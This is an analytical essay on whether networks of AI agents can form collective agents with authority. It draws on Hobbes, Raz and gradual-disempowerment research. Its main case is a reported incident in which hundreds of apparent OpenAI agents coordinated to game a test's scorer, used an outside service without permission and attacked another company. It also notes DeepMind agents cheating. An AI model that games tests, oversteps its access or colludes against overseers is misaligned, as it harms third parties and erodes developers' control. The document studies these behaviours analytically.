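KAM1196A is Grinbaum's main example of the last of these. Its promise was part of its reasoning even while it hesitated, and another agent could appeal to the promise to demand that it act. Grinbaum does not think this shows feelings of solidarity. The agent compared the value of continuing its own run with the value of the information to the group, and gave the information's value to the group as its reason to proceed. He concludes that the Board had practical authority without being a person.

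Self-transcendence by itself is easy to achieve. In a naming game, the winning letter also comes from the agents' choices and then constrains them. Unlike the agents in that game, some of the OpenAI agents cited the group's rules as reasons, so the case for authority depends mostly on the excerpts.

KAM1196A is a weaker example of authority than it looks. The agent that pressed it argued that KAM1196A had little to lose and that many others would gain, and relied on a promise KAM1196A had made, rather than simply giving an order. A court expects people to pay damages whether or not it has persuaded them. If an agent complies only after hearing a good argument, it may be complying because of the argument alone and not because it accepts any authority.

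Two less dramatic excerpts support Grinbaum better. In one, an agent noticed that many others were violating a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. In the other, an agent that had found access to an outside service reasoned that it was free to look because there were no holds on the service and the board had not prohibited its use. That agent treated its peers' silence as permission for something OpenAI had never allowed. Both agents seem to have let a directive, or the lack of one, settle what they could do. This is *de facto* authority, but it belonged to particular rules in particular projects. The claim that one entity, the Board, had authority over 1,200 agents goes further.

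### Was the Board a collective agent?

Grinbaum describes the Board as more than a statistical aggregate but less than a corporate agent. How close it came to being a corporate agent depends on which conditions for group agency it met.

A collective agent has to represent its surroundings. The agents did share beliefs. For example, they thought the test would check how they had passed, but OpenAI ran no such check. This shared mistake is poor evidence of a group view, since agents could have picked it up separately from the same document. Their study of the unexplained restarts that kept interrupting their work is better evidence. One agent blamed a lack of memory, others reported restarts with plenty of memory free, and the theory lost support. Later an agent set up an automatic log so that everyone could see when restarts happened. This resembles a research group revising its views. But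 the agents had no settled way to record which theory the group accepted, and individual agents kept making confident forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

The agents' main shared goal was to find a general way to pass the test, because many had tasks that could not be completed as intended. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, allowing several reasons per agent.

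| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test was scored, or gaining access to the scorer | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective, or returning a favour | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels carefully, but the gap is large. Nearly all of the agents had their own reason to join, and only a quarter mentioned having been given a job. This counts against the idea that a Board commanded its members to attack. It also means the group's main goal was one its members already had, so the incident is not an example of a group acquiring a goal that none of its members shared.

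The agents clearly acted together. The investigators believe they reached milestones that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability would probably have missed. On 11 July, after one agent confirmed a breakthrough, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack quickly rose from about 20% to over 90%. The group may have changed its plan as a single agent would, or hundreds of agents that wanted the same thing may have read the same news and each drawn the same conclusion.

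The Board did worst on having a decision procedure. It had vetoes but no rule about who could issue one, how long to wait for one, or what to do when two agents disagreed. Grinbaum agrees that the Board had no unified way of making decisions. The small team of B and D came closer than the Board to being a collective agent. Its members knew who was responsible for what, followed precedent, and gave one another a chance to object. A large network could contain many such teams, each an agent for a few hours or days, without being an agent itself.

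Membership was loose too, since any agent that found the message board could post on it, and those that refused to attack were still on it. For most of the period, agents could not be sure who had sent a message. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. Some agents then began to sign important messages, and by the end of the day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that a HOLD came from the same agent as an earlier one, but not that the agent had any right to issue it. A company's rules, by contrast, specify which of its officers can sign a contract.

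The evidence on persistence is mixed, though the agents' conventions seem to have lasted better than their attack did. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, probably because some outside process had ended their runs, including all eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. If a company lost its whole board of directors overnight, the shareholders would elect another. Among the agents, a new coordinator was at work by the next day, and agents that arrived after 13 July rediscovered the message board and took up the practice of signing. The attack faded, though this may be because it had not produced what the agents wanted, or because so many ordinary participants had stopped too.

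### Simpler explanations

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased model, so they may have acted alike because they reasoned alike. Agents often understood very cryptic messages at once, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. Similar reasoning can also explain why two agents independently had the idea of a personal mailbox, about five hours apart. Nobody ever used the first mailbox, but some eight hours after the second, another agent inspected a peer's mailbox and decided to adopt the "new convention" itself, so at least one agent was copying. Similarity alone also doesn't explain why some agents coordinated, some volunteered and a few refused. That explanation has to include the different things they had seen and their different budgets.

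A shared interest in passing the test explains a lot more. If a general method would help everyone, an agent that helps to find it also helps itself, and it has good reason to respect a HOLD that keeps others from ruining a useful experiment. It has less reason to help once its own run is about to end, yet several agents left behind information that they could not use, and some described this as altruistic. The investigators also saw only a few explicit trades and did not notice any free-riding, although self-interested agents might be expected to bargain or to leave the shared work to others. The most dramatic volunteers are easier to explain, because many of them thought that they had already failed. One that still had a very large budget concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

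OpenAI's practice of training models alongside other agents may explain what self-interest does not. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He called getting models to work together "a very difficult thing to train". An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This training could explain why the agents treated requests on the message board as instructions. The investigators could not pursue this explanation, because questions about training were outside their remit, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the main model.

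Brown discussed the incident in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview about agent swarms. According to *88小时抵一个人思考4000年* (许), a Chinese news account of the interview, he said the central problem was the models' misaligned values, not the multi-agent design. Highly cooperative agents can work together on the right task or collectively pursue the wrong reward. This is a reasonable explanation of why the agents attacked anyone, but it does not explain why they deferred to one another. Brown also works on the multi-agent research that would otherwise share the blame.

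The agents' training also does not by itself undermine the claim of authority. Soldiers obey orders partly because of drill, and their officers still have authority over them. But training does weaken the idea that the agents' organization arose only from their interactions, because although nobody at OpenAI designed the Board, the company may well have trained its members to be the kind of agents that would form one.

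Finally, the agents had learned from human text how people in organisations talk. Grinbaum accepts that words such as "veto", "owner" and "sacrifice" come from there, and argues that the agents turned this language into a working social order. The veto on the email supports him, since the agent that received the veto changed its plan. But a model trained on many stories about teams may also write "We should obey collective" because a team member in a story would write that. We cannot tell from excerpts alone how much of the talk was this kind of imitation.

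### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that something different would make the organisation break down. To test these predictions, researchers could run a harmless version of the incident in which agents share a message board and have to solve difficult puzzles. They could then change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Change to make | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
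| Near-identical models | Mix agents built on several unrelated models | Common rules form slowly or not at all |
| Shared interest | Make one agent's success reduce another's chances | Agents stop sharing and ignore holds |
| Multi-agent training | Use a version of the model without that training | Agents pay little attention to peers' requests |
| Human vocabulary | Replace words like VETO with meaningless labels that agents have to learn from use | Agents stop complying |
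| Collective agency | Remove the coordinators or block the current plan | Others take over the roles, and the group finds another way to the same goal |

Several of these explanations could be right at once. A company's staff may also have similar training and interests and a common vocabulary, which help to explain how they manage to act as a company. So evidence for one of the simpler explanations would not rule out a collective agent. To show that the group was a collective agent, researchers would need to find that treating it as a single agent predicted its response to such changes better than treating it as many agents with similar aims. The strongest evidence would be if the group carried out a plan that most of its members, asked separately, would have rejected.

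Authority needs a different test. An experimenter could send the same instruction, with no argument for it, from a project's owner, a well-known coordinator and a newcomer with no role. If agents obeyed only the owner, this would suggest that ownership carried authority. If they obeyed all three equally, they would probably just be willing to follow anyone's instructions. If they obeyed nobody until given a good reason, what looked like authority in July may have been mostly persuasion.

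Any such experiment would have to use a different model, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main one and closed it even to its own researchers. Someone with access to the existing records could still answer part of the question. The investigators matched many messages with the agents that read them, so that person could check whether agents that had read a HOLD were more likely to pause than agents doing similar work without having read one.

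## How do networks of people and AI systems compare with corporations and states?

When the OpenAI agents lost their main coordinators on 12 July, they had no rule for replacing them. Corporations and states have such rules, along with much else the agents lacked. The table compares corporations and states with two kinds of network. In the first, a firm gives AI agents operating roles such as buying and bookkeeping. The second is an open network like Moltbook, whose agents have many owners and can join or leave.

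| | Corporation | State | Firm with AI agents in operating roles | Open network of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a member? | Shareholders, directors and staff | Citizens and officials | The same people as in any corporation, and perhaps the AI agents | Any agent that connects; there is no settled list |
| How does it decide? | The board votes and managers act for it | Government, legislature and courts, under a constitution | The board sets limits and AI agents decide within them | Each agent or owner decides separately |
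| What persists when members leave? | Contracts, debts, property and rules | Laws, treaties, debts and territory | The same as in a corporation, plus the agents' instructions and records | Messages, software and habits, as long as someone hosts them |
| What does it own? | Property in its own name | Public property, and it can tax | The firm owns property; its AI agents own nothing | Nothing; each owner has its own machines and accounts |
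| How does it enforce its rules? | Dismissal and lawsuits | Police, courts and prisons | Dismissal for people; restricted access or shutdown for AI agents | Members ignore or block offenders; a host can ban them |
| Who can dissolve it? | Shareholders or a court | Usually only the state itself, or a conqueror | Shareholders or a court; an AI supplier can also halt the agents | Nobody as a whole, unless one host runs it |

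A firm that assigns work to AI agents is still a corporation, with a board, a bank account and an entry in a public register. An open network has none of these, so it is much less like a corporation or a state.

### Debts, armies and endings

In 2015 the British government repaid the last of its bonds from the First World War. The ministers who had borrowed the money were long dead, but the state still owed it. A corporation also keeps its debts when its directors change, because its rules (part of what French called its internal decision structure) attach the debts to the company, not to whoever signed for them. An open network can't borrow on these terms. A lender would have to lend to one of the owners, and would lose the money if that owner went bankrupt, however well the network was doing.

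Corporations normally depend on states to enforce their rules. If a customer does not pay, a firm can sue, but it needs the state's courts to compel payment. The East India Company depended on the state less than most corporations, because it raised its own armies and came to rule much of India. But the British Parliament still transferred the Company's powers to the Crown in 1858 and dissolved it in 1874. No higher body can dissolve a state, although a state can end itself. Czechoslovakia's parliament voted in 1992 to dissolve the country, and the two new republics divided its property.

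Open networks are hard to dissolve for a different reason, which is that even a majority of members may be unable to make the rest stop. Ethereum, a digital currency system, runs on computers with many different owners. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in an investment fund that used it and took about $50 million. Most of the owners switched to new software that reversed the theft. A minority thought this broke the network's rules and kept running the old software, so the network split in two, and neither side could make the other stop. When a company's shareholders disagree this badly, the majority keeps control of the company. Ethereum is not a network of AI agents, but a network of agents with different owners could split in the same way.

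### States and corporations as earlier artificial agents

In *The Handover*, Runciman argues that people have been building powerful artificial agents since the seventeenth century, first modern states and then corporations. People made them for safety and convenience. These agents helped to more than double life expectancy over the past two centuries, but they also fought world wars and exploited colonies. Runciman calls this transformation the "First Singularity", after the "Singularity" that futurists expect from AI.

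Runciman argues that modern states and corporations resemble machines because they can work regardless of who is in them, so people can copy their design. Denmark and South Korea have little else in common, but both became rich with similar institutions. Ancient Rome was enormously powerful, but Runciman does not think it was machine-like, because people found it very hard to transplant models like Rome's elsewhere.

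Runciman does not think that the state is a kind of AI, however. Hobbes compared the state to an automaton but, as Runciman points out, never credited it with an intelligence of its own. A state is no cleverer than the people who run it, but it can do far more than they can. By contrast, the 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations were very good at solving a problem but could not tax or arrest anyone. Runciman worries about what happens when these two kinds of power combine, because states and corporations built AI and are now competing to control it. States and corporations might also cooperate with one another through AI and leave people out.

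List (2021) makes a similar comparison in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. In a conversation with Franklin and Rachman, he called the long debate about group agents a template for AI, though he said not all of it applies. List's comparison includes older groups than Runciman's, such as the Catholic Church, because it covers any group agent, whether or not anyone could copy it. It is also more useful for judging a network of AI agents, because such a network would be easy to copy even if it had no goals.

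According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024), Runciman concludes that societies must adapt their checks on governments and corporations for AI. But many of those checks rely on features of human organisations that AI networks may lack.

### Where the comparison fails

One such feature is that nobody can copy a person. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human expertise takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Copying undermines any procedure that gives each member an equal vote. If an open network gave each agent one vote, an owner who disliked a result could start a thousand more agents and call another vote. States do not have this problem, because nobody can produce a thousand new adults that quickly.

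AI agents also act much faster than the people who might want to stop them. A British public company must normally give its shareholders at least 21 days' notice of its annual meeting, so they have time to read the accounts and organise opposition. One of the OpenAI agents gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. An appeal or audit is of little use if thousands of later decisions already depend on the one under review.

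Near-identical members weaken a group's ability to correct mistakes. List explains the success of Nicholas Miller's imaginary exam student by *Condorcet's jury theorem*. In its simplest form, the theorem says that if voters are each right more than half the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right more often than any one of them. Suppose three people check an invoice and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

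0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three copies of one model are each right 80% of the time and always judge alike, their majority is also right only 80% of the time, so the second and third copies don't improve accuracy. Many checks against fraud require different people to approve a payment. These checks may fail if copies of one model do the approving and the same forged invoice can fool every copy.

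A company can also identify its shareholders and employees, and a state has borders and passports. An open network may have no natural boundary. If an AI agent posts a warning on a message board and a person reads it and changes a password, the person has affected what the network can do, but it is not clear whether that makes him part of it.

Finally, a court can punish a corporation by taking its assets, and List asks what the equivalent would be for AI systems. A firm that uses AI agents still has its own money, but an open network has none, so a fine would have to fall on some or all of the owners. The lack of a boundary and assets is therefore mainly a problem for open networks, though a firm that gives its jobs to AI agents still has to deal with copying, speed and near-identical members.

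### A purchasing department changes hands

A furniture maker has six people in its purchasing department. An assistant collects quotes, a buyer chooses suppliers and places orders, and three reviewers decide by majority vote whether to pay each invoice. The head of purchasing writes the policy, which is to buy local timber unless it costs over 10% more. The board sets the budget and can overrule the head. The firm now replaces the six with AI agents, one role at a time, and keeps all its records and contracts.

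*The assistant.* The firm has the same aims, procedures and commitments, so it is still the same agent. People's judgments still form its policy, so the new AI agent seems to be only a tool. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) proposes three tests for whether people and AI systems form a collective agent. They must have aligned goals, contribute different abilities, and keep working together reliably. It also distinguishes contributions that are part of the group's thinking from those that merely help it. That distinction is hard to apply to the department's old spreadsheet, which supplied prices nobody could remember and worked reliably for years. It may be more useful to ask what the AI agent decides. If it leaves out a sawmill, the buyer will never consider that sawmill, so the AI agent already has some influence over what the firm does.

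After the firm replaces one of its three reviewers with an AI agent, the other two can still outvote the agent if they agree. After it replaces a second, the remaining reviewer votes alongside two AI agents. If the agents are copies of the same model and see the same invoice, they will nearly always agree, so his vote will hardly ever change the firm's view of an invoice. He is still a member in Pettit's sense, because he takes part and knows what his work contributes to, but he has lost most of his influence while still employed. The firm could restore it by letting him veto payments.

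An AI agent starts placing a firm's orders, and the head of purchasing has to approve each one. The agent gets better prices by splitting orders up, so it sends her 400 a day. In an eight-hour day she has 72 seconds for each, so she is now an overseer who approves nearly all of them. The firm's written policy still covers local timber, but it does not mention late deliveries or when to give a supplier a second chance. The agent's choices on those questions become the firm's policy in practice.

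*The head of purchasing.* Another AI agent now writes the policy, and the board approves it once a year. When people reviewed the invoices, the firm could decide to pay even though two of its three reviewers disagreed, but all three had thought about the invoice. Now the firm can have a view about a supplier without any person ever having considered that view. The board's members still belong to the firm, but their only role in purchasing is oversight. The department affects the sawmill's owner and the six former employees, but they don't belong to it.

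The firm is legally the same company throughout, but whether it is the same agent depends on what the newcomers continue. If they keep the firm's promises and decide a sample of old cases as their predecessors did, the firm has changed its staff and kept its policy, as firms often do. If they ignored the records and started over, the firm would have the same name and bank account but would not be pursuing the same plans.

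Replacing people with AI agents also makes later changes more abrupt. Human employees leave at different times and teach their successors. If all six AI agents run on one model and its developer releases a new version, the whole department could start judging differently overnight, without anyone at the firm deciding to change anything.

### Moral judgment in mixed groups

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, the philosopher David Storrs-Fox asks when a group of people and AI agents could be to blame for what it does. A dog that dirties a carpet is not morally guilty, because it cannot grasp moral matters, and many authors think the same is true of AI systems, at least for now. A company made up of people can grasp moral matters through its members. Storrs-Fox imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents work as engineers, managers and quality inspectors. The remaining people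 could still give the company a grasp of moral matters, but he thinks it would be culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that grasp to the action, which requires having people in the right positions.

The furniture firm's head of purchasing was in such a position as long as she had time to look at the orders. With 72 seconds for each, she might never find out about the forced labour. After an AI agent replaces her, the board might learn of it only at the annual review, if at all. On Storrs-Fox's view, there would then be a real risk that the firm as a whole was not to blame for the purchase, however bad it was. This seems wrong if the board arranged things that way, but one could still blame the directors for doing so.

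One might also blame the people in a mixed group as a group of their own. Storrs-Fox replies that they often won't form such a group. The left-handed employees of a company do not have their own goals or act together, and giving all the right-handed employees' jobs to AI agents would not change that. This argument is convincing for staff scattered through a large firm, but less so for a board of directors, which meets and votes as a group even if AI agents do the firm's purchasing.

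*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that people and robots cannot form a collective that is morally responsible for its actions. It also argues that even a robot with every ability a moral agent needs would lack autonomy because of its history. Storrs-Fox could accept the second claim because, on his account, the people supply the moral grasp. Studies of how mixed groups behave would help, but *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* notes that most network research has looked at groups of only people or only AI systems.

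### Fully automated corporations

If AI agents took over every role in the furniture firm, it would be a fully automated corporation. *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that once AI systems match people at most mental work, such firms could have beliefs and goals distinct from those of their members, and could solve problems that no single member could.

According to the report, AI firms could also be much more centralised than human firms. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people, so a large company needs layers of managers to pass information up and instructions down. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, more or less literally. The employees might all be copies of one model, although the report does not settle how much such copies can gain from working together. In its account, groups of AI agents now often gain more from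 doing many things at once than from specialising.

These predictions are in tension. If one AI agent directs a thousand copies of itself, there is little reason to say the corporation has goals distinct from that agent's. The report's case also rests mostly on analogy with human organisations. Argentina's government has nevertheless considered giving AI-run corporations legal status.

### Trials of AI-run businesses

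The best-known trial is much smaller. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which told it that it owned a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers.

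Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. But it lost money, and Anthropic's employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business. Claudius's instructions described it as the owner, but the two companies could rewrite them or close the shop whenever they liked.

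Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reported on a second phase, in which the shop had newer models and better tools and had expanded to New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* says that the shop became profitable, but that people could still manipulate it and it still made legal errors. It adds that without strict guidelines the agents were often too friendly to be good at business. Anthropic had also put an AI chief executive above the shopkeeper. CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*, a short summary of Anthropic's report, says that discounts then fell by about 80%. The business was still tiny, with a quarterly sales target of $15,000.

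The second phase shows that AI agents could run a simple shop at a profit by late 2025, and more recent models would probably do better. Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the management together, so the results don't show which change helped most. The staff who bought from the shop also knew about the experiment, and some enjoyed tricking the agents. There is no sign that the shop had acquired a goal of its own, since Anthropic had told it to make a profit.

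### When institutions need people less

The furniture maker used to have practical reasons to listen to its purchasing staff, because they could resign, go on strike or refuse to pay a dishonest supplier. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly for a similar reason. People influence institutions deliberately, as voters and consumers, but also because institutions need their work and cooperation. If AI systems can replace that work, people may lose much of their influence without anyone planning it.

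In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms produce what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI systems did most of the work, people's wages would shrink, and so would their influence over what firms produce.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. One explanation is that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing armies. *Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble a rentier state. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to shoot, but AI systems doing the same job might not refuse.

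Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have less and less say over the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford necessities.

Both outcomes could happen without any AI system disobeying. Each firm might adopt AI because its competitors had, and each AI agent might do exactly what its firm wanted. Obvious remedies could also make people more dependent. If a state that no longer relied on its people taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would rely entirely on the state.

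### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise long before they lose them. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' fear of a failure can cause it even if the bank was sound. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

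The omission is serious because people have rarely given up power without a fight. The British monarchy lost much of its power after a civil war in which Parliament's side executed Charles I, and after a revolution forty years later. That loss can look peaceful today because the government still acts in the king's name, although he has almost no say in what it does.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, however. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and they think AI surveillance could make protest much harder. Jedlička shows that the future is less predictable than a steady decline, but not that resistance would succeed.

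Tom Davidson raises different objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guesses that these risks are about a tenth as likely as a small group seizing extreme power, or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals. He thinks handing decisions to AI could be good if it shared people's aims, since people are often selfish and incompetent. He also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appear. His second point depends on whose aims the AI shares, because an AI agent that served the furniture maker perfectly would still have no reason to look after the company's former staff.

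The argument may also overstate how much institutions serve people because they need those people. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly no longer work or fight but do vote. Norway has earned substantial oil revenue for decades and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. These cases suggest that elections and laws can protect people whose labour the state does not need. They are weaker evidence about a future in which the state needs hardly anyone's labour, because pensioners and Norwegians still live among people whose work and cooperation the state needs.

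Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the change by tracking, for example, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. Such figures could miss a lot, because the furniture maker's records would show that a person had approved every order the AI buyer placed. Counting how often the firm cancelled an order after someone objected would reveal more.

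## What could give such a collective authority?

The furniture maker's head of purchasing kept her formal authority while an AI agent made most of the decisions. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* describes how this could happen to a whole society. Each decision to hand a task to an AI agent may be sensible, but together they leave people with formal authority but without effective control. Even if a network ends up making the decisions, whether anyone ought to obey it is a separate question.

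### Being obeyed, having a right to be obeyed, and legal power

After a crash, a passer-by puts on a yellow jacket and directs traffic. Drivers follow his signals, although the law gives him no power over them. If he is guiding them safely round the wreck, they also have good reason to obey. A government in exile may have legal power under its country's constitution long after people at home have stopped obeying it. If a statute lets a ministry seize a minority's homes, the ministry has the legal power to do so, and its officials may well obey its orders, but it has no right to their obedience.

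*De facto* authority also takes more than force. A locked gate keeps people out without having any authority over them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state has *de facto* authority when it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them, or some important group such as officials, think it has a right to be obeyed. A state can have this kind of authority even if that belief is false.

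Suppose fifty haulage firms share a loading yard, and their AI agents book the docks. A few bookings at dock 4 fail, some agents start to avoid it, and one posts a notice that dock 4 has closed. Drivers obey the notice because they assume it came from the yard's manager, but the manager knows nothing about it and the dock works. The network has *de facto* authority over the drivers, but it has no legal power, and its notice gives them no good reason to avoid the dock. Some of the OpenAI agents obeyed holds on their message board in much the same way.

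The word "legitimate" can hide this difference. The encyclopedia's entry on *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes whether power is justified, the normative concept, from what people believe about it, the descriptive concept used by the sociologist Max Weber. A survey of the drivers could show that the dock notices were legitimate in Weber's sense, but not that the drivers ought to obey them.

### Hobbes on actors and authors

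Hobbes explained how a multitude of people could give one body the right to rule them, beginning in chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated". According to *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (Springborg, 2007), this chapter has no counterpart in Hobbes's earlier versions of the theory.

Hobbes calls someone who acts for another person an *actor*, and the person who owns the action its *author*. Authority is the right to do something, and the actor gets it from the author. For example, if a woman sends her brother to buy a horse for up to £500 and he agrees to pay £450, she owes the money as if she had made the deal herself. But if he agrees to £800, she owes nothing, and the seller should have checked what she had authorised.

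A crowd has many wills, so Hobbes thinks it can become one person only if every member consents to a single representative. The representative's actions then count as the members' own, within any limits the members set.

Chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, uses this idea to explain the state. People who follow only their own judgment cannot protect themselves from outsiders or from one another. So each agrees with all the others to hand his right to govern himself to one man or assembly, on the condition that they do the same. Each also agrees to accept as his own whatever this ruler does for the common peace and safety. The ruler can then use everyone's strength to make people keep their promises.

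Hobbes requires little consent. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, he says that people who voted against the ruler authorise its acts as fully as those who voted for it. He also accepts that rulers can gain sovereign power by conquering enemies who then submit to save their lives.

Even so, the OpenAI agents did not meet Hobbes's conditions. Nobody represented them all, and any of them could issue a VETO. Hobbes says a body in which every member can block the rest is not a representative, because it will often be unable to speak. He also thinks uniting for a single battle is not enough, since the members will fall out once they no longer have a common enemy.

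Hobbes gives several reasons why bees and ants can live together without a ruler when people cannot. Their private good is the same as the common good, they do not compete for honour or think that they could run things better, and they cannot use words to make something bad look good. AI agents could resemble either bees or people, depending on how people set up the network. OpenAI's agents mostly had a common interest in passing the test, while DeepMind's competed for credit and some cheated. But all these agents have language, so they could mislead one another even if they wanted the same thing.

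### Who would be the authors?

An AI agent may write that it will obey the group, as KAM1196A did, but an author can only give the group rights that it has. OpenAI's agents had no right to break into Hugging Face, so even a unanimous vote could not have given their message board that right. Hobbes also says that children and the mad cannot be authors of what others do for them, unless they later gain the use of reason and judge those actions reasonable. Today's AI agents may reason well enough to pass that test, but an agent that stops running when its task ends cannot be held to a promise afterward.

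Users are better candidates. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming game, applies Hobbes's terms to AI agents that buy and sell for people. A man who lets an agent book his hotels is the author of the bookings it makes within his limits, and a hotel that lets an agent sell its rooms is the author of those sales. But when thousands of agents deal with one another, they settle on going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised. If all the hotels' agents stopped offering refunds, the man would be the author of his non-refundable booking, but not of the practice that left him no other choice.

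Developers control what their agents can do, but this does not make them authors of everything the agents do. OpenAI told its agents to pass a test and never authorised them to attack another company. It may still be to blame for the attack, just as someone who leaves a dangerous dog loose may be to blame for a bite he never wanted. A developer could also volunteer to be what Hobbes calls a *surety*, someone who promises to do something if another person fails to. For example, it might promise to refund buyers whenever an agent built on its model took their money and delivered nothing.

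Something can have a representative without being able to authorise one. Hobbes's examples included a bridge, a hospital and a pagan god. Officials held property in the god's name, but the god could not authorise them, because "an idol is nothing". Their authority came from the state. Similarly, a court could appoint someone to speak for an open network like Moltbook. That person would have real authority, but it would come from the court.

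On Hobbes's account, then, a network of AI agents could have authority that people gave it, within the limits they set. It could not acquire authority over people just because its members organised themselves.

### How a small actor becomes a large one

In Hobbes, a crowd becomes a Leviathan through an agreement. For Callon and Latour, an actor becomes large by coming to speak for many others and making their relations with it last. An agreement is one way to do this, but so are machines, contracts and habits.

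In a later essay, Latour (1999) asks readers to set aside their belief in any real difference between small and large actors. His example is Louis Pasteur's laboratory, which filled the French newspapers in 1881. For its anthrax vaccine to work, farmers had to use some of the laboratory's methods on their farms. A few people in Paris therefore came to influence how farmers all over France looked after their animals, though no one had voted for this.

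The coordinator PHASEONE[big], a small example, gained influence because other agents passed on the work it assigned. It lost most of that influence within days, probably in part because nothing kept the other agents from leaving. A company that kept its users' contracts, ratings and payment details would be much harder to leave. If "the network" raised its fees, an investigator could ask who hosts it, who speaks for it and how hard it is to leave, and might find that a single firm controls it.

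This approach explains better than Hobbes's covenant how an actor comes to be obeyed, since few people have signed such a covenant. But a protection racket can also grow by making many shopkeepers depend on it, so durable relations alone do not give anyone a right to rule.

### Authority as a service

The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of that right needs no covenant. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is the *service conception*. Its main idea, the *normal justification thesis*, is that an authority is justified to the extent that people are more likely to do what they have good reason to do by following its directives than by deciding for themselves.

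Suppose forty farms draw water from one river during a dry summer. Each farm has an AI agent that reads soil sensors. The agents exchange information with each other and with people who check the river, and every morning the network tells each farm whether to pump. Asha, one of the farmers, wants to water her potatoes when they need it, and she does not want the river to run dry.

Over 100 days, Asha would choose correctly on 70 by herself, and the network would on 90. If their mistakes are independent, both would be right on about 63 days, only the network on 27, only Asha on 7, and neither on 3.

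| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asha right | 63 | 7 |
| Asha wrong | 27 | 3 |

If she always obeys the network, she does the right thing on 90 days. They disagree on 34 days, and the network is right on 27 of them. If she followed her own judgment on a random half of those 34 days, she would be right on only about 80 days in all.

This example also helps explain Raz's *pre-emption thesis*. As Himma explains it in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, an authority's directive should replace the reasons it depends on, instead of being one more reason to weigh alongside them. The network's directive already reflects the dry soil, so if Asha treats the dryness as a further reason to ignore the network, she counts it twice. But if she can see a burst pipe that the sensors have not detected, she has reason to think this is one of the seven days when she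 is right and the network is wrong.

The network can also help by coordinating the farms. If the river can supply only twenty farms a day, the farms need to take turns. A neighbour who knows his own soil better than the network does may have little reason to take its advice on watering, but he still has good reason to follow its rota, because he cannot arrange one by himself.

Under Raz's test, only the farmers' own reasons count. If the company that ran the network earned a commission on electricity, the network might tell farmers to pump too often, and it could then fail the test even if it predicted the weather perfectly. Raz also excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, so a network would have no authority over whom Asha married, even if it were very good at predicting happy marriages.

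Placani (2021) doubts that people can know when an authority meets Raz's conditions. Asha can see that her potatoes survived, but not whether they would have done better if she had ignored the network.

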